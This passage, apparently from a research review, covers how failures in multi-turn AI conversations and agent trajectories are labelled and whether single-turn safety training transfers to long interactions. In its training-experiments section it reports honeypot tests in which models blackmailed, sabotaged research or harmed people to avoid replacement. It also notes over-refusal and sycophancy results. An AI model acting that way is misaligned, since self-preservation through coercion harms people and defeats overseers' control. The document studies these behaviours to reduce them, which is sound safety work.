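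Experts disagreed by up to about 60%, according to In and colleagues. This is probably a percentage of the steps that at least one expert marked, since the shares above would then give an average disagreement of 56% between two experts. Across all the steps in a run, most of which nobody marked, the experts agreed far more often.

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of how to do the task. In one example, an expert who thinks the agents should start by searching the web blames the step where they wrote code instead, while an expert who accepts either approach blames a later step. But the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a thorough expert would also mark many steps that nobody else did. The percentages don't show how much of the disagreement comes from differences of opinion and how much from differences in thoroughness.

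#### Were the early scores too low?

In and colleagues claim that the models were capable and that the poor results on Who&When came from assuming a single right answer. To show this, they ran each model three times per log and ranked the steps by how often the model named them. They then compared this ranking with the experts' ranking on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to steps all the experts marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings.

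These results show that current models can find many of the steps that experts find. They don't show that the old scores were an artefact, because the models, the runs, the number of attempts and the measure all changed at once. Zheng and colleagues kept the single right answer, and models newer than GPT-4o still scored two to three times as high on the short runs, so the early failures were at least partly due to the models.

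If two experts working independently agree on a given step only about half the time, no judge model can match both of them the rest of the time. A perfect score against one expert's labels would partly reflect that expert's taste.

### Asking where the line was crossed

People agree much better on a different question. In *OS-Sentinel*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 204 recordings of agents operating Android phones, half safe and half unsafe. A recording counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step, and the label marks the first such step. Annotators used written definitions of ten kinds of risk, including privacy violations and destructive actions.

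Two annotators independently judged a random 20% of the recordings to check the labels. Their agreement on whether a recording was safe had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe recordings, that means they gave the same verdict about 89% of the time. Their answers for where the first unsafe step occurred differed by 0.41 steps on average.

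The question is not the only reason for this. Before labelling began, annotators removed recordings that were incomplete, contained personal information or had no clearly definable unsafe behaviour, leaving only about 18%. Most of those kept have between 5 and 12 steps, which gave annotators less room to disagree than a 33-step run would. The 20% sample was about 41 recordings, and perhaps 20 of those had an unsafe step to locate.

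Still, the two questions differ, because answering "What caused this?" means imagining a conversation that never took place. The labeller has to imagine a better step and everything that would have followed, then decide whether the ending would have changed. Two people can read the same record with equal care and imagine different continuations.

"Where was the line crossed?" is about the record itself. The first unsafe step is

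$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{step } t \text{ crosses the stated line}\}.$$

A labeller can read from the start and stop at the first match, without knowing how the run ends. In the brokerage account example, most people would choose the order that sold the index fund, because the agent moved $60,000 there without asking. They would be less likely to agree on the cause. One might blame the vague instruction, another the decision to look up recent returns, and a third the lack of any plan to check with the user. Each answer suggests a different fix, and all three might work.

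Labeling the first unsafe step is enough to train a model to stop, or a classifier to raise an alarm, as in *CompanionSafe*, but it doesn't explain why the model reached that step.

Labellers also need a clear rule to apply, and somebody has to write it. No common safety policy forbids a model from congratulating a user on an investment gain. A developer could add a rule that the model must mention the risk once a user reveals that half their savings are in one company. Labellers would then agree that the third reply in the shares conversation broke the rule. But whoever writes the rule would have to make the difficult judgement instead, deciding in advance what share of savings is too much to hold in one company and whether a warning from an earlier conversation counts.

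Models may fail at this task even when people agree on the answer. Sun and colleagues tested several detectors, using models up to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on finding the first unsafe step. Detectors got partial credit for near misses and full credit for correctly calling a recording safe. The best one scored 31.4 out of 100. A detector that called every recording safe would have scored 50, so these detectors must have raised many false alarms.

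### Planting the flaw

A developer who writes the conversation can decide in advance where it goes wrong, so nobody has to find the mistake afterwards. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test judge models. Its generator writes pairs of conversations about the same reference document, in machine learning, biomedicine or finance. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in a turn chosen beforehand, and the other has none.

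The flawed assistant makes one of seven types of mistake: it contradicts itself, evades the question, buries the answer, invents an answer, forgets an earlier instruction, fails to ask for clarification or refuses a question it could answer. The assistant in the better conversation faces the same difficulty. For example, if the flawed assistant invents an answer to a question the document doesn't cover, the better one also gets a question the document doesn't cover, but admits that it doesn't know. A judge therefore can't identify the better conversation just by noticing an awkward question. It gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

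Planting the flaw doesn't guarantee a correct label, because the generator may not follow the plan. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations, and the team then applied further filters.

| Stage | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | – | 1,200 |
| Plan is coherent | 6 | 1,194 |
| Conversations follow the plan | 163 | 1,031 |
| All other claims match the document | 210 | 821 |
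| Judges don't all get the same result | 118 | 703 |
| People found no problem (sample only) | 17 | 686 |
| Hardest 5% removed | 34 | 652 |

The 54% survival rate makes planting seem to fail slightly more often than it does. It excludes 118 pairs that were dropped because every judge got the same result on them, so they couldn't help rank the judges. Many of those pairs may have been good. The automatic quality checks passed 821 pairs, or 68%.

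Some errors also remain in the published set. The team read 120 of the 703 pairs and found that 17 had a wrong or ambiguous label. At that rate, the 583 pairs they didn't read would include about 83 more. Removing the hardest 5% of pairs can eliminate at most 34 of these, which leaves around 50 in the published set, or 7% to 8% of it.

Such errors matter more when the data is for training. Mislabelled pairs are concentrated among the hardest, so Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on equal numbers of pairs from different difficulty levels. The version trained on the easiest 60% scored more than twice as high on clean pairs as the version trained on the hardest 20%. Difficulty itself may account for part of that gap, but the result suggests that a few thousand conversations with sound labels are more useful than a larger set with doubtful ones.

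The choice of generator also affects which judge looks best. When Tang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the generator, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh among 21 judges and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other judges kept almost the same order. A developer who uses one model to plant flaws should therefore use a different one to judge them.

### Asking a panel for one verdict

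The alternative is to label the trajectory as a whole instead of locating the step where it goes wrong. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a family of small models that do this for agents. As with the phone recordings, a trajectory is unsafe if any step is unsafe, even if the closing message is harmless.

The team used two kinds of label. For more than 100,000 training trajectories, the label was set before the trajectory was written, much as in RankJudge. A planner chose the type of risk, where it would appear and whether the agent would handle it safely, and other models then wrote the trajectory to match. About 52% passed the quality checks. The rest had faults such as unreadable tool calls or content that didn't match the planned label.

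Four models from different developers (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen's QwQ) labelled the 500 trajectories in the test set. Each model read the full record, judged it safe or unsafe, and identified the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm. All four gave the same verdict on 273 trajectories. Two human experts separately reviewed each of the 227 on which the models disagreed, with a third to settle disputes. People also checked a fifth of the unanimous cases and found no errors.

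The four judges split on 45% of cases, which is a lot for a yes-or-no question about trajectories that average nine turns. Four independent judges would split about that often if each were right 86% of the time. All four would then almost never be wrong together, which fits the clean spot check. But models that learned from similar text may share blind spots, and a check of about 55 cases wouldn't reveal a rare one.

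The panel keeps the work manageable because people review only the contested cases. It also replaces credit assignment with a simpler task, since none of the labels in *AgentDoG* identify the step at fault. A developer can use such labels to filter out bad trajectories or to train a guard model. Improving the agent itself requires either outcome supervision, with the data requirements described above, or training methods that account for a reply's effect on later turns.

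### Harm without a single bad turn

All of these datasets, whether or not their errors were planted, depend on there being a bad step to find. Some conversations go wrong gradually, with no single reply that anyone would object to. The shares conversation comes close to this, because the congratulations and the note to the spouse are each defensible, and most of the harm comes from one following the other.

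Suppose five replies each fall short of the ideal by 0.2, and a labeller marks a reply unsafe only if it falls short by at least 0.5. Under the rule that a conversation is unsafe only if one of its replies is, this conversation counts as safe, even though its total shortfall is 1.0.

Looking for the reply that caused the harm doesn't help much. If the conversation does harm when the total exceeds 0.9, correcting any one of the five replies brings the total down to 0.8 and prevents the harm. All five are therefore decisive, and a rule that picks the earliest decisive reply would select the first. If the replies are the same but the threshold is 0.7, correcting one is not enough, so none is decisive.

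A labeller can try to avoid this problem by judging each reply in light of everything before it and marking where the running total first passes some threshold. That gives a definite answer, but it blames only the reply that happened to pass the threshold. A model trained on that label might learn to be cautious in round four while still flattering the user in rounds one to three.

Pipelines that plant flaws in conversations exclude gradual harm by design. Tang and colleagues discard a pair if the flaw spreads to another turn or a second flaw appears, because their scoring requires exactly one flaw. This makes sense for testing judges, but as a source of training data it would yield conversations in which an otherwise excellent assistant makes one mistake.

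The same technique could produce examples of gradual harm if the developer stopped asking for a turn number. A generator could write one conversation in which the assistant keeps to its standard throughout, and another in which it lowers that standard slightly in every reply. The developer would know which conversation was worse without identifying where it went wrong, and the method of Lang and colleagues requires only one preference between two finished conversations.

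## Training experiments: does single-turn data carry over to longer interactions?

Developers have less need to find the bad reply in a long conversation if they can train a model well without long conversations. A model that has learned from single exchanges why it shouldn't flatter people about money might also detect the problem in the third round of the conversation about the employer's shares. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting results on how often such transfer happens.

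### Advice to users that changed how an agent acts

The strongest evidence for training on short data comes from Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic. Their main tests are honeypots in which the model, working as an agent, could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in an average of 22% of runs across the three honeypots.

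They considered three causes of this behaviour. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, or bad habits from training in other skills might have carried over. Safety training might also have failed to cover some settings, so that the model fell back on its pretraining data, which includes a lot of fiction about treacherous AI. They mainly favoured the third explanation, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was chat without tools. Better safety data removed most of the misconduct, and later reinforcement learning didn't bring it back. Even the model without the better data improved during reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning wasn't the cause.

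The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like the tests, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new replies with an added instruction to think openly about ethics and act transparently, removed the instruction, and trained on the result. This lowered the rate to 3%. The assistant behaves well in every transcript in both sets, but it explains why in the second set and often just continues with its task in the first.

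| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice chats without the final rewrite | – | 19% |
| Advice chats, full pipeline | 3 million | 1% |

The short data are the advice chats, in which users bring Claude their ethical dilemmas. In the last step of the pipeline, Claude rewrites each reply to better fit the constitution. Without that step, the trained model did hardly better than the untrained one, so short, on-topic chats helped very little without high-quality replies.

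The model trained on the advice chats also got the best overall score on an automated audit that went beyond the honeypots, ahead of the models trained on either size of the test-like set. Anthropic had used the test-like scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

This impressive result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of turns. Each advice record holds one prompt and one reply, but Kutasov and colleagues contrast chat with agentic data, and a five-round advice conversation would also count as chat. They show that a model can carry judgement from other people's dilemmas over to its own, but not that one round teaches this as well as five would. For the same reason, Claude 4's failures don't prove that single-turn data was at fault.

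In another experiment, the team left the user's messages unchanged but wrote more varied system prompts and added definitions of tools that the model never needed. The original training environments had mostly paired a harmful request in the user's message with a simple system prompt or none. With the changes, honeypot scores improved faster during training. The team calls the effect substantial in the introduction but "small but significant" in the results section. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, the tools may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the model became safer as an agent without longer requests or any training on agentic tasks.

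### Teaching the reasons before the chats

If explanations matter so much, a developer could teach them separately. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents about its intended values and the reasons for them. It then fine-tunes the model on single-turn conversations.

A toy experiment shows why training on explanatory documents before chats might help. Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same chats, which expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these tastes to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and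 the second took more pro-American positions on politics. A short example is consistent with many lessons, and the documents influenced which one the model learned.

In the serious test, which resembles Anthropic's honeypots, an agent handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by causing harm. Training on documents and then on single-turn chats cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone reduced the rate nearly as much. For comparison, models fine-tuned without the documents, on chats in which the assistant writes out its reasoning before it replies, had rates of 48% and 14%.

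More single-turn data improved results further. Li, Wichers and colleagues varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents needed between 10 and 60 times fewer chats to reach a given score. But on Qwen3-32B, training on chats with written reasoning eventually caught up without any documents, and both methods ended with scores near zero. This is the clearest success for single-turn data alone in these experiments, but it rests on one training run at each size and on a test that had become too easy to tell the methods apart.

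Training on documents alone can have little effect on behaviour in realistic tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of text about fictional AIs that behave well. A second copy was trained on text about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three were then trained on reasoning, maths and coding, with no safety training. The copies differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. On realistic chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same in most cases, and on agent tests neither differed reliably from the third copy.

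This conflicts less with *Model Spec Midtraining* than it seems to. OpenAI used stories about AI conduct instead of explanations of a specification, and left out the alignment chats that Li, Wichers and colleagues found essential. Achieving the 5% result probably requires both stages, not short chats alone.

#### Short data and persistent users

Few users in the agent tests argue back. A Google DeepMind team adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash and included tests with users who do. The training chats were single-turn, mostly requests for difficult advice. In one test, Gemini plays a therapist, and another model plays a client with delusions who tries over many rounds to get the therapist to endorse them. In another, an auditor model has five turns to make Gemini violate a stated trait, and can push harder, ease off or try something else at each turn.

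Fine-tuning on the short chats improved results on all four of the team's alignment tests, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. The therapist test is the closest anyone has come to the conversation about the shares, since in both, the harm comes from agreeing with someone who needs to hear otherwise. The result shows that short data helps with persistent users, but the team didn't train a version on longer conversations, so it's unknown whether longer data would help more.

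The team also points out that some faults barely appear in a single exchange. For example, a model's tendency to change its mind whenever the user objects can't show up until the user has objected. Short examples also caused a fault. To teach the model to take appropriate initiative, the team wrote chats in which it asks the user to clarify a vague request. Each chat was sensible, but the trained model began asking users to clarify everything, including "What is 1+1?"

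### Safety scores that fall in conversation

The opposing case is strongest for models that handle both images and text. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of safety training on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, including three earlier methods that use single-turn data (TIS, SPA-VL and SaFeR-VLM). The paper's own method first trains the model on generated dialogues of up to ten rounds. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which a tutor model scores every reply and adapts the next user message to it. The reward for a dialogue combines the average score with the score of the worst turn, so that a good average can't hide one bad reply.

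| Model and added training | Safe on single prompts | Safe in conversations | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, none | 48.3% | 12.6% | 35.8 |
| 3B, TIS | 73.2% | 26.9% | 46.3 |
| 3B, SPA-VL | 73.5% | 23.8% | 49.7 |
| 3B, SaFeR-VLM | 72.0% | 32.4% | 39.6 |
| 3B, SaFeR-Steer | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3 |
| 7B, none | 56.2% | 24.7% | 31.6 |
| 7B, TIS | 82.5% | 36.7% | 45.8 |
| 7B, SPA-VL | 77.1% | 37.3% | 39.9 |
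| 7B, SaFeR-VLM | 74.5% | 55.2% | 19.3 |
| 7B, SaFeR-Steer | 87.9% | 64.9% | 23.0 |

Hu and colleagues summarize this as a loss of over 40% in safety when models aligned on single-turn data move to conversations. That figure is in percentage points, and it doesn't fit every model. The larger SaFeR-VLM model lost only 19 points, fewer than the model with multi-turn training, although it also started lower. The models with no added safety training lost 32 to 36 points, so large drops aren't limited to models trained on single-turn data.

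Part of the drop comes from the scoring. The judge rates the safety of each reply from -3 to 3, and reserves 3 for a firm, neutral and concise response. A correct refusal that lectures the user gets 2. A reply to a single prompt needs a 3 to pass, while the replies in a conversation must average at least 2.8, so a six-turn conversation can lose only one point in total. The smaller TIS model scored 73% on single prompts. If it had the same chance of getting a 3 on every turn, and the turns were independent, it would pass between 15% and 49% of six-turn conversations, depending on how many of its other replies got a 2. Its actual score was 27%.

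That calculation assumes every turn is as hard as a single harmful prompt, which is too pessimistic for the many conversations that open harmlessly. Even so, the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much training fails to transfer. It is better to compare different models on the same conversations. On these, SaFeR-Steer beat the best single-turn method by 23 points at the smaller model size and 10 at the larger. It also scored best on single prompts, so the multi-turn training didn't weaken it on simple cases.

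#### Training on one turn or several

Hu and colleagues also trained the smaller model on single-turn and multi-turn versions of their data. Without training on either version, 12.6% of the model's conversations passed. Fine-tuning on single-turn data raised the pass rate to 21.8%, but adding reinforcement learning on single-turn data lowered it to 17.1%. The pass rate was 41.6% after fine-tuning on multi-turn data and 55.5% after reinforcement learning on multi-turn data.

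This is a large difference, but the experiment has only two settings, so it doesn't show whether two rounds would have been enough or whether the benefit keeps growing up to ten. The training dialogues average 6.2 rounds, so with equal numbers of examples, the multi-turn version would contain about six times as many replies. The test conversations also came from the same pipeline as the training dialogues, which favours a model trained on those dialogues.

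SafeMT, another team's test, removes that last advantage. It reports how often simulated users got the smaller model to do something harmful in conversations of different lengths.

| Rounds | Before training | After SaFeR-Steer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 6.2% | 76% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 16.7% | 60% |
| 6 | 38.4% | 17.7% | 54% |
| 8 | 33.5% | 20.8% | 38% |

The model improved at every length, but by less in longer conversations, so the gains from training on dialogues also carry over only partly to longer ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the longer conversations in their tests also contain stronger and better-hidden attacks, so neither their results nor those for short data isolate the effect of length.

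### Multi-turn training against single-turn rivals

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses text-only models. In each of three iterations, a red-team model tries to provoke a target model over up to five rounds, and both then learn from the results. To score a reply in the middle of a conversation, the pipeline continues the conversation from that reply and from an alternative, then compares the endings, so it doesn't have to decide which step was at fault.

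The baselines include MART, an earlier method that also pits two models against each other, but only in single exchanges. The table shows the rates of harmful replies to single prompts from BeaverTails and to three-round dialogues from CoSafe.

| Model | Training | BeaverTails | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None added | 24.5% | 41.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | MART | 15.5% | 26.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | MTSA | 11.5% | 18.8% |
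| Llama 2 7B | None added | 21.5% | 39.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | MART | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | MTSA | 10.4% | 15.4% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that safety learned over several rounds carries over to single ones, and their figures clearly support this. The figures also show that single-round training carries over to conversations. On CoSafe, MART achieved 64% of MTSA's improvement with Zephyr and 69% with Llama 2. On single prompts, it achieved 69% and 59%. If MTSA's advantage came from longer training conversations, we would expect its lead to be wider on CoSafe than on single prompts, but it was wider only with Zephyr. MTSA may be the better method regardless of the number of rounds.

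Against live attacks from the MTSA red-team model, single-round training produced only about half of MTSA's improvement. MTSA's target model had trained against earlier versions of that attacker, so some of its advantage comes from familiarity. But MTSA also worked against two unfamiliar multi-round methods, cutting their success rates against Zephyr from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%.

The training results for MINT-Safe, the set of simulated image-and-text dialogues, give some support to each side. Zhu and colleagues used 7,000 of the dialogues for reinforcement learning and gave extra weight to turns where the model's sampled replies varied most in safety. On eight-round conversations from SafeMT, the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave unsafe replies 28.1% of the time, down from 48.9%. The rate was 30.9% for the same model trained on SPA-VL, a set of about 100,000 single-turn examples.

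By that measure, the short data did almost as well, but the model trained on it gave less helpful replies. A judge comparing each trained model's helpfulness with the original's preferred the MINT-Safe version in 63% of decided cases and the SPA-VL version in 33%. Many of SPA-VL's safe replies were apparently bare refusals. With another base model, SPA-VL training roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests on one benchmark, while MINT-Safe training slightly reduced them.

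But when Zhu and colleagues trained the model on the dialogues alone, the gains were modest. The model often recognized a harmful aim and answered anyway. The dialogues had their full effect only after the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 single-turn refusals. The model learned how to decline from the single exchanges, and it seems to have learned from the dialogues when to decline and what else to offer.

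### Four hundred short examples with opposite results

These comparisons all change both the data and the training method. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) held the data fixed and trained five models, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, on the same 400 preference pairs. Each pair contains one harmful request, a safe reply and an unsafe one. They then ran seven multi-turn safety tests, five with a simulated user who adapts to the model.

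For Llama-3.1-8B, the average failure rate was about 60% before training. It was 60% after ordinary fine-tuning, 59% after direct preference optimization, and 27% after training with Li, Li and colleagues' method. In each safe reply, their method gives more weight to words that lead towards a refusal, which it identifies by comparing the model with a copy that has lost the ability to refuse. In each unsafe reply, it lowers the probability of the words at only a few positions, and of their likely substitutes.

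Part of the gain comes from the trained Llama refusing more often in general. It refused 17% of safe prompts that merely sounded dangerous, up from 5%. A gentler setting reduced this to 12% while keeping the failure rate at 31%. The paper's tables also contain suspicious repetitions. One 27-billion-parameter Qwen model has the same starting scores as Llama on all seven tests, which must be a copying error. The Llama results don't depend on those entries, but some comparisons across models might.

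If the main result holds, single-turn data can contain more useful information about conversations than standard training uses. Poor results from single-turn data may then be due as much to the training method as to the number of turns.

#### When short data can guarantee anything

The same paper proves that a low training loss on single prompts can't guarantee safe conversations, because two models can have identical losses on every training example and still behave completely differently after a conversation history that wasn't in the training data. The proof applies to training on any finite set of situations, including a finite set of conversations. Small risks also accumulate over a conversation. If the chance of an unsafe reply is at least $p$ in every round before the first failure, the chance of at least one in $T$ rounds is at least $1-(1-p)^T$. For a 3% risk per round and ten rounds,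 that minimum is 26%.

A guarantee requires assumptions about how conversations resemble the training examples. Let $R_T$ be the expected number of unsafe replies in $T$ rounds. Then

$$R_T \le \left[1-\rho\left(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B + L.$$

$B$ is the risk the original model would have at the points the trained model reaches. Some of those points express the same harmful intent as a training example, and $\rho$ is their share of that risk. $\Delta$ measures how strongly training suppressed unsafe continuations in the training examples. The slack $\varepsilon$ measures how much the risk can differ between a short prompt and a conversation with the same intent, and $L$ is any new risk that training created elsewhere.

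Suppose training makes unsafe continuations ten times less likely in the examples, the examples cover 80% of the risk, and training creates no new risk. If moving to a conversation can change the risk by a factor of two, the bound falls to 52% of $B$. If it can change the risk by a factor of four, the bound is larger than $B$ and does not guarantee an improvement. The bound guarantees an improvement only when the reduction from training is larger than the square of this factor, and nobody knows how large the factor is for real conversations.

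This guarantee doesn't cover the conversation about the shares. The user there has no harmful intent, so no dangerous request in the training data corresponds to that conversation. Any transfer to it would have to come from a more general lesson, like those in the advice chats.

### Why the results might disagree

Part of the conflict is probably due to content, since Anthropic's successful short data explains principles, while the single-turn image datasets mostly teach safe answers to risky questions. Kutasov and colleagues found a fivefold difference between transcripts that gave reasons for good behaviour and transcripts that showed the same behaviour without reasons. Li, Wichers and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they expanded a bare list of rules. One model twisted a safety rule to justify harm in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding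 more detailed rules cut it only to 12%. But principles can't be the whole explanation, since the 400 pairs in *TRACE* teach refusal and still carried over under one training method.

The tests also require different kinds of transfer. An agent in a honeypot may read thousands of words of email, but the outcome usually depends on one decision, and a model that has learned to think carefully about dilemmas can apply that skill to it. A persistent user gives the model another chance to fail in every round and can build on whatever it conceded earlier. The agent's trajectory can therefore be closer to a single exchange even when it is longer in tokens. Google DeepMind's results suggest that short advice data helps with both kinds of test, but without a version trained on conversations for comparison, they don't show how much of the difficulty with persistent users remains.

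Model size is a weaker explanation. The best results for short data come from Claude, Gemini and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, while MTSA and the main experiments in *SaFeR-Steer* used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The larger SaFeR-VLM model lost half as many points in conversation as the smaller one, but for TIS the loss was almost the same at both sizes. In *TRACE*, all seven standard methods made one 27-billion-parameter model worse in conversations than it was before training. Bigger models may benefit more from good short data, but being bigger isn't enough to make ordinary short data work for conversations.

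The tests that support short data may be too close to saturated to show a benefit from longer data. Once training on advice chats has cut the rate of harmful actions to 1%, a multi-turn version of the data can't do visibly better on the same test. The near-zero results in *Model Spec Midtraining* have the same limitation. The conversation tests used as evidence against short data still leave plenty of room for improvement, with even SaFeR-Steer's 7-billion-parameter model failing 35% of conversations.

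The better-performing data sometimes had fewer tokens than the data it was compared with, and sometimes more. Anthropic's advice chats won with about 1/28 of the text, which makes their success more striking. SaFeR-Steer's fine-tuning set contains some 80,000 replies in fewer than 13,000 dialogues, which makes its advantage over single exchanges harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues count tokens, but for a different comparison. Including the tokens used to generate the continuations, training on replies throughout a conversation took 20% more tokens than training only on the last reply.

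The kind of test and the quality of the replies probably explain more of the disagreement than the number of turns does. This judgement rests on experiments that differ in many ways, so a direct comparison could easily overturn it.

### The experiment that would settle it

A fair test would vary only the number of turns. The same model would write training conversations of one, two, four and eight turns about the same kinds of situation, with the same rewriting and filtering. To keep quality equal, the pipeline would have to rewrite each reply before the simulated user responded to it, so later messages still made sense.

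If the token counts are equal, the version with longer conversations covers fewer situations. At 500 tokens a round, 3 million tokens make 6,000 single exchanges but only 750 eight-round conversations. If training on single exchanges gave better results, their greater variety might be the reason. The experiment would therefore need another comparison, with 750 situations in every version and unequal token counts. It would also have to train on every reply, because training on only the last would use just one reply from an eight-round conversation, the same number as from a single exchange with an eighth of the text.

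The experiment would then put the trained models through several unsaturated tests: single prompts, agent tasks, adversarial users, and ordinary users who mean no harm but gradually persuade the model to change its position. No published experiment does all of this. The closest is a small one by Graf and colleagues, who added about 10,000 generated conversations to the training of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, and cut the same conversations to different maximum lengths.

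The test compares a model's reply to a request at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request alone. A judge picks the better reply, so a score of 50% means the conversation did not make replies worse on balance.

| Longest added conversation | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| 1 turn | 40.2% | 38.9% |
| 2 turns | 43.5% | 41.6% |
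| 4 turns | 41.8% | 42.9% |
| 8 turns | 41.9% | 40.9% |

Single-turn data produced 86% of the gain from eight-turn data in fine-tuning and 66% in preference training. It produced 64% on a related measure, which compares the fine-tuned model's replies with fixed answers from GPT-4. Two-turn data did about as well as eight-turn data on all of these. Extra chat data explains more than half of the improvement, though not all of it, as Graf and colleagues emphasize.

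They didn't equalize token counts, so the gain from one turn to two may partly reflect the extra text. Scores didn't rise from two turns to eight even though the text grew again, which is better evidence that the additional length wasn't needed. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

The experiment also measures the quality of ordinary answers, not safety. Each request in the test makes sense without the earlier messages, and nobody puts the model under pressure. If the pattern did hold for safety, two-round conversations would be good value, because they cost only 2.3 times as much to generate as single exchanges at GPT-5.6 Luna's prices. They could teach a model to stand by a warning when the user objects. But they would be too short for the conversation about the shares, where the request in round five is so hard to handle because the model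 left out the warning in round three.

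## What records of real use show about conversation length

If people rarely went past two rounds, two-round data would cover most real conversations. Single-turn data would be even easier to justify if most people asked only one question.

### Most chats are short, but many replies have a history

The older public logs fit that defence fairly well. *WildChat* (2024) describes chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers keep the logs. About 59% of those conversations ended after one round, and 3.7% went beyond ten. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million chats from a website where visitors could try out and compare models. About 67% of those chats are single exchanges, according to *ThoughtTrace* (2026).

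Newer collections contain longer conversations, but they also come from different groups of people. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *ShareChat* by searching web archives for links to chats that users of five services had made public, and found 142,808 chats. The chats in *ThoughtTrace* come from research participants who also described their tasks to the researchers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) covers 4,000 customer-service conversations from live traffic.

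| Log | Median rounds | Mean rounds | Replies that follow an earlier round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 | 2.02 | 50% |
| WildChat, first release | 1 | 2.52 | 60% |
| WildChat, later release | 1 | 1.61 | 38% |
| ShareChat | 2 | 4.62 | 78% |
| ThoughtTrace | 4 | – | – |
| Customer service | 3 | – | – |

The last column follows from the mean. Every conversation has one first reply, so if the mean length is $m$ rounds, a fraction $1-1/m$ of all replies follow at least one earlier round. Even in the later WildChat release, which has the shortest conversations, this fraction is more than a third. Counting whole conversations doesn't support the defence either. Between 33% and 41% of the conversations in the two older logs have more than one round, compared with 4.5% of the samples in Tulu 3.

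The logs probably differ as much because of how conversations were selected as because of when they were recorded. People tend to share a chat because something interesting happened in it, which favours longer ones. The later WildChat release may favour shorter ones. Its average user message has almost 2,000 tokens, compared with 135 in ShareChat, so many entries may be pasted documents or automated jobs. Conversation length also depends on the product. In ShareChat, conversations with Perplexity, a search service, average 1.4 rounds, while those with ChatGPT average 5.3 and some last hundreds of rounds.

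Users who reply to a model once often reply again. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied English chats from ShareChat and WildChat in which the user replied to the model at least once. Users replied an average of 6.9 times per conversation in ShareChat and 3.3 times in WildChat. When the model had made a claim or recommendation that could be checked, 29% of the replies asked for support or disputed it, and single-turn training data contains no such replies.

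The customer-service figures also show that simulated conversations can differ in length from real ones. Real customers wrote a median of 19 words per message, and about 5% of conversations reached ten rounds or more. Simulated customers wrote 111 words per message and typically continued for six rounds, which was longer than the typical real conversation. The simulation also capped conversations at eight rounds, so it left out the longest ones.

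Conversation lengths on companion chatbots have a much longer tail. *PIPPA* (2023), a set of role-play chats from Character.AI, has a median of 10 turns, a mean of 40 and a maximum of 11,491. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) gives the lengths of 531,044 companion chats from a single day in October 2022. Half had ten or fewer messages and 0.1% had more than 5,000, so the longest 0.1% held more messages than the shorter half combined. Because of this tail, the mean doesn't stabilize as the sample grows, so the paper gives a mean only for chats of up to 100 messages.

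### Sessions with agents

Conversations with agents tend to be longer. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 16,000 sessions, half from public datasets and half from opt-in logs of an assistant their organization had deployed. Users sent at least two messages in 76% of sessions. Those sessions had a median of 10 user messages and a mean of 26, with an average of 99 tool calls.

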